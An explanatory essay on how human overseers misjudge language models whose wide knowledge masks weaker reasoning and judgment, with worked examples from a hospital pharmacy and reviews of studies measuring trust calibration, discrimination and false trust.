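# How overseers misjudge AI systems that know more than they can reason

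## What it means for trust in an AI system to be calibrated

Trust in an AI system is well calibrated when a person's confidence in the system's answers matches how often those answers are right. If a doctor thinks a program's diagnoses are 80% likely to be correct, and about 80% of them are, the doctor's trust is well calibrated. Calibration matters most for overseers, the people who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's output, or rate it so that developers can train the system on the ratings. Many overseers now work with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. These models have very wide knowledge, which people easily take as a sign of sound reasoning.

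Suppose a hospital pharmacist spends a morning checking a language model's comments on prescriptions. The model flags that ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, sharply raises blood levels of the muscle relaxant tizanidine. The pharmacist looks this up and finds it correct. The model is also right about two rarer interactions. In the afternoon, the pharmacist reviews the case of an 88-year-old woman who lives alone and has fallen twice this month after feeling dizzy when she stood up. Her blood pressure is slightly above the guideline target. The model recommends another blood pressure tablet and cites the guideline accurately, and the pharmacist approves it.

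Every fact in that recommendation was correct, but the extra tablet makes another fall more likely, and for this patient a broken hip would be worse than a slightly high reading. The pharmacist had learned a lot from the morning's checks about how well the model recalls drug interactions, but almost nothing about how well it weighs risks.

### Knowledge, reasoning and judgment

An AI system's knowledge is the facts and learned procedures it can recall, such as the interaction between ciprofloxacin and tizanidine. Reasoning is drawing conclusions that it can't reach by recall alone. If the woman's chart shows that her dizziness began two days before she started a new tablet, then the tablet did not cause the first dizzy spell. That conclusion isn't in any reference book because it depends on her chart. Judgment is weighing considerations and deciding when no fixed test settles the answer,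 such as when choosing between a lower reading and a lower chance of falling.

Recall and reasoning are hard to separate in practice. If a model's training text included thousands of similar cases, the model may recall an answer that a pharmacist would have to work out. An overseer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

Weaknesses in reasoning or judgment are always specific to particular kinds of task. Current systems reason very well in some areas and poorly in others, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which concrete tasks a system performs reliably. Lin contrasts this with the popular habits of dismissing the models as mere autocomplete and treating them as human-like minds, both of which mean judging the system as a whole.

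### Trust and reliance

Trust is the overseer's belief about how likely the system is to be right, and reliance is what the overseer does with its output. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling or attitude. The pharmacist overrelied by approving the tablet. Dismissing the morning's warning about ciprofloxacin would have been underreliance.

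Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, traces the idea to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). This habit does harm only when the advice is wrong. An overseer who approves everything unread shows the bias in full, but if the system is right 95% of the time, that overseer will overrely on only one output in twenty, and the other nineteen approvals will look like good work.

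These ideas come from research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The machines were mostly autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. Parasuraman and Riley set out much of the vocabulary in 1997. "Use" means voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of fault-free hours. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, and operators have good reason to start ignoring them.

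They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. Operators then get whatever tasks are not automated. A hospital that gave its pharmacist the model and then halved the time for each chart would be an example, and the pharmacist's error would be partly the hospital's fault.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

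*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See think that too much trust on the ship and too little in the mills only partly explain such cases. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude, so it is broader than a belief about accuracy. Only the belief can be compared directly with the machine's record.

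Lee and See list several factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on automation, including workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation, lack of time and the operator's self-confidence. People who trust a machine moderately may still do the job by hand if they trust themselves more. A pharmacist with forty charts left may approve a system's recommendations without trusting them much. Another pharmacist may trust the recommendations but still check each one because a signature carries legal responsibility.

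In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) measured both trust and intended reliance in 56 people from an Italian technical university, mostly computer science students. In each of seven trials, participants watched a short video, answered a question about the order of events, and then saw an answer presented as an AI's. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully.

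Trust strongly predicted delegation, with the odds of choosing a stronger form about fifteen times higher when a participant's trust was one point above their own average. Yet participants chose to verify or reject in 79% of the trials where they rated their trust at 3 or 4, and in 26 trials they rejected the AI's help despite rating their trust at 3. Willingness to delegate also rose gradually over the seven trials without a matching rise in trust, perhaps because of growing familiarity or fatigue.

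The 79% figure probably overstates how cautious the participants would be in practice, because they were stating an intention with no consequences attached, and promising to verify takes less effort than verifying. Still, a trust questionnaire alone would have missed both the caution and the drift, so someone judging an oversight arrangement needs to observe what overseers do as well as ask what they believe.

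### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. If a system's accuracy ranges from 50% on some work to 95% on other work, but an overseer's trust only moves between 75% and 80%, the resolution is poor.

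Specificity concerns what an overseer's trust applies to. An overseer with high functional specificity trusts each function of a machine to a separate degree, while one with low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole machine. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which is how well trust keeps up with changes over time. Temporal specificity matters for language models whenever a developer replaces the model without changing the interface.

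An overseer's trust can be calibrated on average and still lack specificity. Suppose a model is correct on 95% of questions about drug interactions and 60% of recommendations that require weighing risks, and an overseer sees equal numbers of each. The model's overall accuracy is 77.5%. An overseer who trusts every answer at 77.5% is calibrated on average, but their trust is 17.5 points too high for the recommendations and 17.5 points too low for the drug interactions.

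The pharmacist in the opening case does worse than this. Interactions are easy to look up, so most of the pharmacist's evidence about the model comes from them. The pharmacist's 95% trust is accurate for interactions, but the pharmacist extends it to the recommendations, where it is 35 points too high. Specificity is the property that fails when somebody mistakes knowledge for judgment, because a well-founded belief about the model's recall is applied to a different function. More evidence about recall would only strengthen that belief.

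Lee and See's account helps to explain how trust spreads in this way. They distinguish trust based on performance, meaning what a machine has done, from trust based on process, meaning how it works, and note that people infer process from performance. On that account, the pharmacist saw correct facts and inferred that they came from a competent clinician's way of thinking. This kind of inference is often correct with human colleagues.

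People do not always generalize like this. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See add that how specific trust is depends on the operators' goals and the information available to them. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control performs badly, and who may lose trust in the cruise control alone or in the car's other automated systems too. Unlike the process-control operators, participants in Keller and Rice's 2009 study of these two patterns tended to treat a perfectly reliable aid and an unreliable one beside it as a single unit.

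### How language models differ from autopilots and alarms

A driver can see that cruise control and parking assistance have separate buttons. A language model offers one text box for checking grammar, recalling drug interactions and advising on a frail patient, so nothing on the screen separates these functions. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this generality can give users an illusion of universal competence.

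The output also takes a different form. An alarm is either on or off, so an operator can score it as right or wrong. A model's answer may run to several paragraphs and contain nine sound sentences and one bad one, so accepting all of it is partly right and partly overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models tend to produce errors in the same fluent, confident language as facts.

Older automation also tends to have visible limits. An autopilot, for example, sets off a cockpit warning when it disconnects. Language models can decline to answer, but they rarely do, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot express uncertainty reliably. The overseer therefore sees much the same kind of answer whether the model does a task well or badly.

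Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people keep their beliefs about such a system separate for each task. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks, with its accuracy fixed in advance at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer alone or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

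Participants' beliefs about accuracy carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a participant's belief was at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture task expecting 90% accuracy would therefore start travel planning with a belief about 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task expecting 30%, even though the travel planner was the same for both.

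Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A participant who doesn't know how the experiment works may sensibly expect a system that is good at one thing to be somewhat better than average at another. This carry-over becomes a problem when the abilities are unrelated and new evidence comes in too slowly to correct the first impression.

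The participants were slow to correct it. Before each task, they said how far one right or wrong answer would shift their belief, and Biswas and colleagues used these replies to calculate how much weight each person gave to prior expectations. Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier trials. One wrong answer should then lower it by 70/10, or 7 points. On average, participants' beliefs moved about half as far as this calculation required.

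There is evidence that people vary their trust in AI by task. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, participants compared their comfort in relying on a language model with their comfort in using ordinary search. They consistently preferred the model only for emotional companionship, and they trusted it least, relative to search, for answering medical questions. But comfort can vary by topic without matching the model's accuracy. Medical question answering also involves both recall and judgment, often in the same reply, so a person who adjusts trust by topic can still miss the difference between them.

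Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues also had a large advantage over most overseers, because they saw the correct answer after every trial. The pharmacist can look up a drug interaction in a minute. But if the woman falls at home three weeks later, the pharmacist may never hear of it, and anyone who does will struggle to tell whether the new tablet caused it.

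## Testing what a system knows apart from how well it reasons

In the examples above, the system's accuracy on each kind of task was already known. In practice, somebody has to measure it and write a capability profile, which lists the system's tasks, its accuracy on each, and whether its errors come from missing facts or from poor use of the facts it has.

Published test results seldom measure what a system knows separately from how well it reasons. Developers usually report accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and many of those questions mix recall with reasoning. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the uneven abilities of language models, describes a further problem with exams written for people, such as the bar exam, whose examiners could assume that no candidate had memorized thousands of books. The essay also gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 model from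 OpenAI, which did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because the earlier problems were in its training text.

### Building a profile

The tester first lists the tasks the system does at work, splitting them finely enough that accuracy could differ between them. For the hospital pharmacist's model, the list might include naming drug interactions, working out whether a drug could have caused a symptom, and recommending whether to add a tablet.

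The tester then writes questions for each entry. Recall items require only a fact, such as whether ciprofloxacin raises blood levels of tizanidine. Reasoning items supply every fact the model needs. For example, the tester might give the dates of a patient's doses and symptoms, state how quickly each drug acts, and ask which drug could have caused the first dizzy spell. The tester uses made-up drug names so that the model can't answer from memory. Combined items present the same cases with the real drug names but leave out how the drugs act, so the model has to recall that and then reason.

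Judgment is harder to test because it has no answer key. A tester can give cases to several experienced pharmacists and score the model only on those where they agree, but this leaves out the cases where good pharmacists disagree, which probably require the most judgment.

Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 recall items and 65 of 100 reasoning items right. With only 100 items of each kind, chance affects the scores, so the model's true accuracy probably lies between 89% and 98% for recall and between 55% and 74% for reasoning. The gap is real, but it could be as small as 20 points or as large as 40.

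The combined items test whether these two scores predict how well the model does when it needs both recall and reasoning. If each case needs one recalled fact, and errors of recall and reasoning are independent, the model should get 0.95 × 0.65, or about 62%, of the cases right. A score of 45% would suggest that the model often fails to use facts it can state when asked directly. A score of 80% would suggest that it has seen similar cases in training and is recalling whole answers, in which case the tester needs new cases.

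The model's overall accuracy depends on its mix of recall and reasoning. If a fifth of its outputs are recall and the rest are reasoning, every 100 outputs will contain one recall error and 28 reasoning errors, an accuracy of 71% before any overseer corrects them. A pharmacist who checks only the facts will catch at most one of the 29 errors.

### Real and invented worlds

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used made-up names on a much larger scale. They renamed the people, places and organizations in a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also moved all dates by the same amount, which kept events in order.

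A language model then wrote roughly 6,300 short encyclopedia-style pages about the invented world, and a matching set with the real names restored. As a check, Gu and colleagues told a model that the names were disguises and asked it to guess the real subject of each page. They threw out every page whose subject it guessed correctly.

They also wrote 1,200 questions in both versions. One asks for the namesake of the actor Ryan Reynolds's birthplace, which is George Vancouver. Its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan, whose birthplace is Metronis. Both questions take the same steps, so a difference in score should come from what the model already knows about the real world. Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage gap:

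knowledge advantage gap = score with real names − score with invented names

They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, got these scores:

| What the model had to work with | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One search for documents | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
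| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the necessary documents, among others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The bottom row comes closest to testing reasoning alone. When given the facts, GPT-5-mini did about as well in an invented world as in the real one. Three other models did better in the invented world, and Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts had interfered with their reasoning about the real one.

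The gap in the second row therefore comes mostly from difficulty finding documents. A single search found 56% of the necessary documents in the real world and 45% in the invented one. An overseer who has only seen a system search familiar material should expect it to do worse on a new drug or a company's internal files.

Supplying the text did not always eliminate the gap between real-world and invented-world scores. In another task, a model had to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. GPT-5-mini could read every page it visited, but it reached the target in 52.3% of attempts in the real world and only 30.6% in the invented one. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that a link to Ghent leads towards Brussels. Someone who saw only the real-world score might credit all of that success to planning.

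Renaming removes only the knowledge attached to names, so a model can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. A new name can also reveal information about the original. Gu and colleagues warn against turning Tokyo into Torioka, which still sounds Japanese. Drug names would need particular care, because an ending such as "-floxacin" identifies the type of antibiotic. Building both worlds cost only about $372 in model fees, so testers can afford to make new ones when a model may have trained on the old ones.

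### Varying the facts and documents supplied

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, kept each question the same and changed what came with it. Doctoral students wrote the questions from theoretical research papers published between 2023 and 2025, and listed the concepts that each answer required, such as theorems and formulas. Fourteen models then answered under four conditions. On average they got:

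- 55.9% right with the question alone
- 75.4% with the list of concepts
- 62.9% with documents that contained the concepts
- 51.2% with those documents plus others that were on the same topic but no help.

The differences help show where the errors arise. Models lost 12.5 points when they had to find the concepts in the documents themselves, and another 11.7 when distracting documents were added. Even when given the right concepts, they got a quarter of the answers wrong, and those errors are the closest to failures of reasoning alone.

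Models with similar reasoning scores can differ greatly in how much distracting documents affect them. With the concepts supplied, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 83.8% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.9%. Distracting documents lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points but lowered Gemini's by 14.6. Gemini scored 53.7% with those documents, well below the 64.2% it got with no documents. An overseer who attached a folder of loosely related papers would have made Gemini's answers worse.

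Some of the loss may be due to truncated texts. Because certain models could not take in long inputs, Ying and colleagues cut the middle out of texts above a default limit of 30,000 characters, which could have removed theorems the models were supposed to find.

How the questions were chosen also affects the results. A question qualified only if an older model failed it three times without the concepts and then, with them, got it right at least once and wrong at least once. The 75.4% is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary research questions, and the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

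This screening was meant to ensure that models could not answer without being given the concepts, but newer models answered more than half of the questions that way. They may have learned the concepts in training or worked them out. The question-only score measures both knowledge and reasoning, because the questions still require several steps of derivation, though Ying and colleagues treat it as a measure of knowledge.

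### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Both of these designs judge reasoning mainly by final answers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, argue that this is not enough, because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. They distinguish three:

- Memorization is reproducing text from training almost word for word. It tends to fail when the wording of a question changes.
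- Comprehension is answering from learned associations that do survive rewording. Their example is a question about where Sammy might go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options.
- Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which earlier results determine both what to do next and when to stop.

A math problem may require reasoning from one model but only comprehension from another that has seen thousands like it, so it is risky to classify questions just by reading them. Some of the guide's examples are debatable. One of its comprehension questions is whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney beat the buzzer" is plausible. But a person might recall that Rooney played soccer and that buzzers belong to basketball, then infer from these facts that the sentence is implausible.

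Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, and propose two scores for it. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that are correct, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If a model writes two ten-step solutions and gets one step wrong, its step validity rate is 95% but its verified solution rate is 50%. The verified solution rate matters more to a pharmacist, since one wrong step can ruin a dose calculation.

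A trace can also be correct without having produced the answer. A tester can check for this by changing a step that should matter, such as a number halfway through a calculation, and seeing whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Where recall and reasoning overlap

A profile like this assumes that recall and reasoning are distinct enough to test separately, but there is good evidence that they overlap. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions, nearly all of which needed no deduction, to models whose reasoning trace users can switch on or off. The models still recalled more with the trace on. The advantage lasted, and often grew, when each model had up to 100 attempts at a question, so the traces helped the models recall facts they otherwise almost never produced.

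Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

Related facts helped too. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with the trace off, but with it on, it listed the kings and got the name right. False facts reduced accuracy. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the trace was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

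A recall score therefore depends on how the tester runs the model. Testing recall with the trace off and reasoning with it on would compare two setups, and an overseer may be using only one of them. But "reasoning" here means only writing a trace, and listing kings until the right name comes up mostly helps the model remember. The experiment shows only that switching the trace off does not isolate knowledge, not that recalling a fact and drawing a conclusion are the same task.

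Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, place tasks on a continuum from knowledge to reasoning, according to how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer, rather than splitting them strictly into two kinds. The two ends still behaved differently when they tested 16 openly available models on 24 benchmarks. Asking models to work step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 models, a statistically significant improvement, while knowledge scores rose in nine and showed no significant change overall. Within a family of models, knowledge increased fairly consistently with size, but reasoning improved less regularly.

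Wang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three models just before they answered multiple-choice questions. On two knowledge benchmarks, a simple classifier could often identify the correct option from this activity. On two reasoning benchmarks, it did little better than always guessing the most common option, except with one model. The models were fairly small, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have found separate mechanisms for knowledge and reasoning.

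The two papers tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps recall. Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts without giving answer options, whereas many of the knowledge questions that Wang and colleagues used were multiple choice. Thinking longer probably helps most when a fact is hard to recall, and seeing the answer in a list makes recall easier.

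In another test, which any tester could repeat, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", making that the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply on a set of science questions, though adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. The models seem to have been recognizing correct answers more than working them out. They may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely right.

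The distinction between knowledge and reasoning is useful in practice, even if a model uses much the same machinery for both. If its answer becomes correct once the tester supplies a missing fact, then a reference book or a better search will help the overseer. If the answer is still wrong after the tester has supplied every fact, the overseer needs to check the argument.

### Frontier systems in late 2026

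Most of the models in these experiments are now old or small, so the results don't show that current AI systems reason badly. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists criticized AI companies' pursuit of famous problems but accepted that AI can now solve major ones. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

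Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, has been just as fast. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 30-point difference is a good reason to test a system in the setup its overseers will use.

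Results on ordinary paid work are lower. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the best reported score, 41.3%, for that model at a high effort setting. The other models in that comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. These projects test many abilities at once, so a failure might come from poor judgment, a broken file or a misread brief.

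In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A proof is verifiable because a computer can check each step, but there is no similar check for a decision about a frail patient's blood pressure. In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola suggest a compatible explanation for uneven ability, that progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce.

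Mineault and colleagues' main example is a small programming job. They asked leading models from late 2025 for a web page for practicing three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but often set up impossible positions, such as one with White to move and Black already in check. The programs already included a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix this fault, but they expect such failures to remain hard for people to predict.

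A profile should also include some tasks as long as the real work, because short questions don't show how reliability falls as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Mineault and colleagues find that real models do somewhat better than a constant error rate would imply, but reliability still falls quickly. They estimate that the tasks a leading model completes 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. Anthropic's Mythos completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, which implies that it would complete 80% of those that take about three hours.

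A test result also needs a date and a model version. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, the top score was more than sixteen times higher. An overseer still relying on the old figure would have rejected a lot of good work.

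## Measuring whether an overseer's trust fits the system

To find out whether an overseer's trust fits a system's capability profile, a tester shows the overseer answers already marked right or wrong, but hides the marks. The tester then records either the overseer's confidence in each answer, which measures trust, or whether the overseer accepts it, which measures reliance.

### Calibration error

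The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by the overseer's confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose an overseer is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 40, of which 26 are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 15 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The overseer was overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, but ECE ignores the direction of the difference. Even a perfectly calibrated overseer will rarely have an ECE of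 zero in a small sample, because each group's accuracy varies by chance.

ECE can also look good when trust is wrong for every task. Take the model that gets 95% of recall questions and 65% of reasoning questions right, and an overseer who sees equal numbers of both and is 90% confident in every answer. All the answers fall into one group with 80% accuracy, so the ECE is 10 points. But the overseer's confidence is 5 points too low for recall and 25 points too high for reasoning. An overseer who was 80% confident in every answer would have an ECE of zero.

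### Discrimination

An overseer with the same confidence in every answer cannot decide which ones to check. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties usually counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + half of the ties) / all pairs

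An AUC of 1 means that the overseer rated every right answer with more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so halving every rating would change the calibration but leave the AUC the same.

Pooling different tasks can inflate AUC. Suppose an overseer knows the model's accuracy on each task, and so assigns 95% confidence to every recall answer and 65% to every reasoning answer. With equal numbers of each, the pooled AUC is 0.73, but the AUC for each task alone is 0.5 because the overseer can't tell right answers from wrong ones within a task. The overseer's trust has good specificity, but it doesn't help decide which reasoning answers to reject.

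The same measure applies to an AI system's confidence in its own answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people can sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used ECE and AUC to compare a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading its explanations. The study, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had 301 American participants and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and Google's PaLM2.

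Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and gave GPT-4o-mini trivia questions to answer in a few words. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

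Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's numerical confidence. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions, and those who got trivia questions were told not to look anything up. Their ratings therefore depended mostly on the text of the explanation.

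In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 others read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The table also includes a simulation, explained below, in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
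| ECE (lower is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC (higher is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people reading the default explanations could tell them apart only a little better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and they call the corresponding difference in expected calibration error (ECE) the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence.

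Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest were about nine words long and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants' average AUC for telling correct from incorrect answers was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest, and the statistical evidence moderately favored no difference.

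Participants were least confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident with "I am sure". This wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, because each question appeared with all three versions across different participants. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model with accurate wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. This narrowed both gaps for all three models.

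The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best scores on the same ratings they were analyzing. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, both worse than the figures in the table but better than the results with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

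Better trust did not produce better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer and then chose their own. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM2, while the models themselves were right 52% and 47% of the time. When participants departed from the model's answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the answers they rejected were right in 39%. Matching the wording didn't improve this, because recognizing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Recognizing doubt still helps an overseer who can ask someone else.

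The choice of questions accounts for some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of model confidence, so they included unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those that participants saw. Someone who knew the model's usual accuracy and expected the same in the experiment would have been overconfident by 22 percentage points.

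All three models are now obsolete, and the numbers are weak evidence of how well people judge current systems. The design is still useful because a tester can run it with any system, any set of marked answers and the people who will oversee that system. When a provider doesn't reveal a model's internal probabilities, a tester can ask the model to state its confidence instead, though Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that this is less accurate.

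### Acceptance rates and false trust

Many overseers never state a probability. They only approve a prescription or send it back, so a tester has to measure their trust from these decisions. The two basic measures are how often the overseer accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A low rate for right answers shows underreliance, and a high rate for wrong answers shows overreliance.

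Accuracy averaged over all questions can hide people's failure to catch an AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 46 of which it got right and 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the questions the model got right but made no meaningful difference on those it got wrong.

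The overall accuracy of an overseer's decisions is also hard to interpret without knowing the system's accuracy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI floor" for the success rate of a job candidate who relies on the lowest-effort strategy, such as submitting the AI's output unread. Similarly, an overseer who accepts every output from a system that is right 80% of the time will make the right decision 80% of the time.

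False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is closer to what a patient or customer cares about. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define it as:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

If the system is right with probability p, and the overseer accepts a share H of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, this becomes:

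false trust = (1 − p)F / [(1 − p)F + pH]

Suppose an overseer accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, the overseer accepts 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones out of every 100, so false trust is 14/90, or about 16%. If the system is right only half the time, the overseer accepts 47.5 right answers and 35 wrong ones per 100, and false trust rises to about 42% even though the overseer's acceptance rates haven't changed.

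False trust therefore can't be compared between studies that use different shares of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The 25 participants who saw answers without explanations accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so their false trust was 47.3%. False trust would have been about 9% if the system had been right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, even though these participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

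A low false-trust figure can also come from excessive caution. An overseer who accepts only the two most obvious answers out of a hundred may have no false trust while rejecting dozens of good answers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

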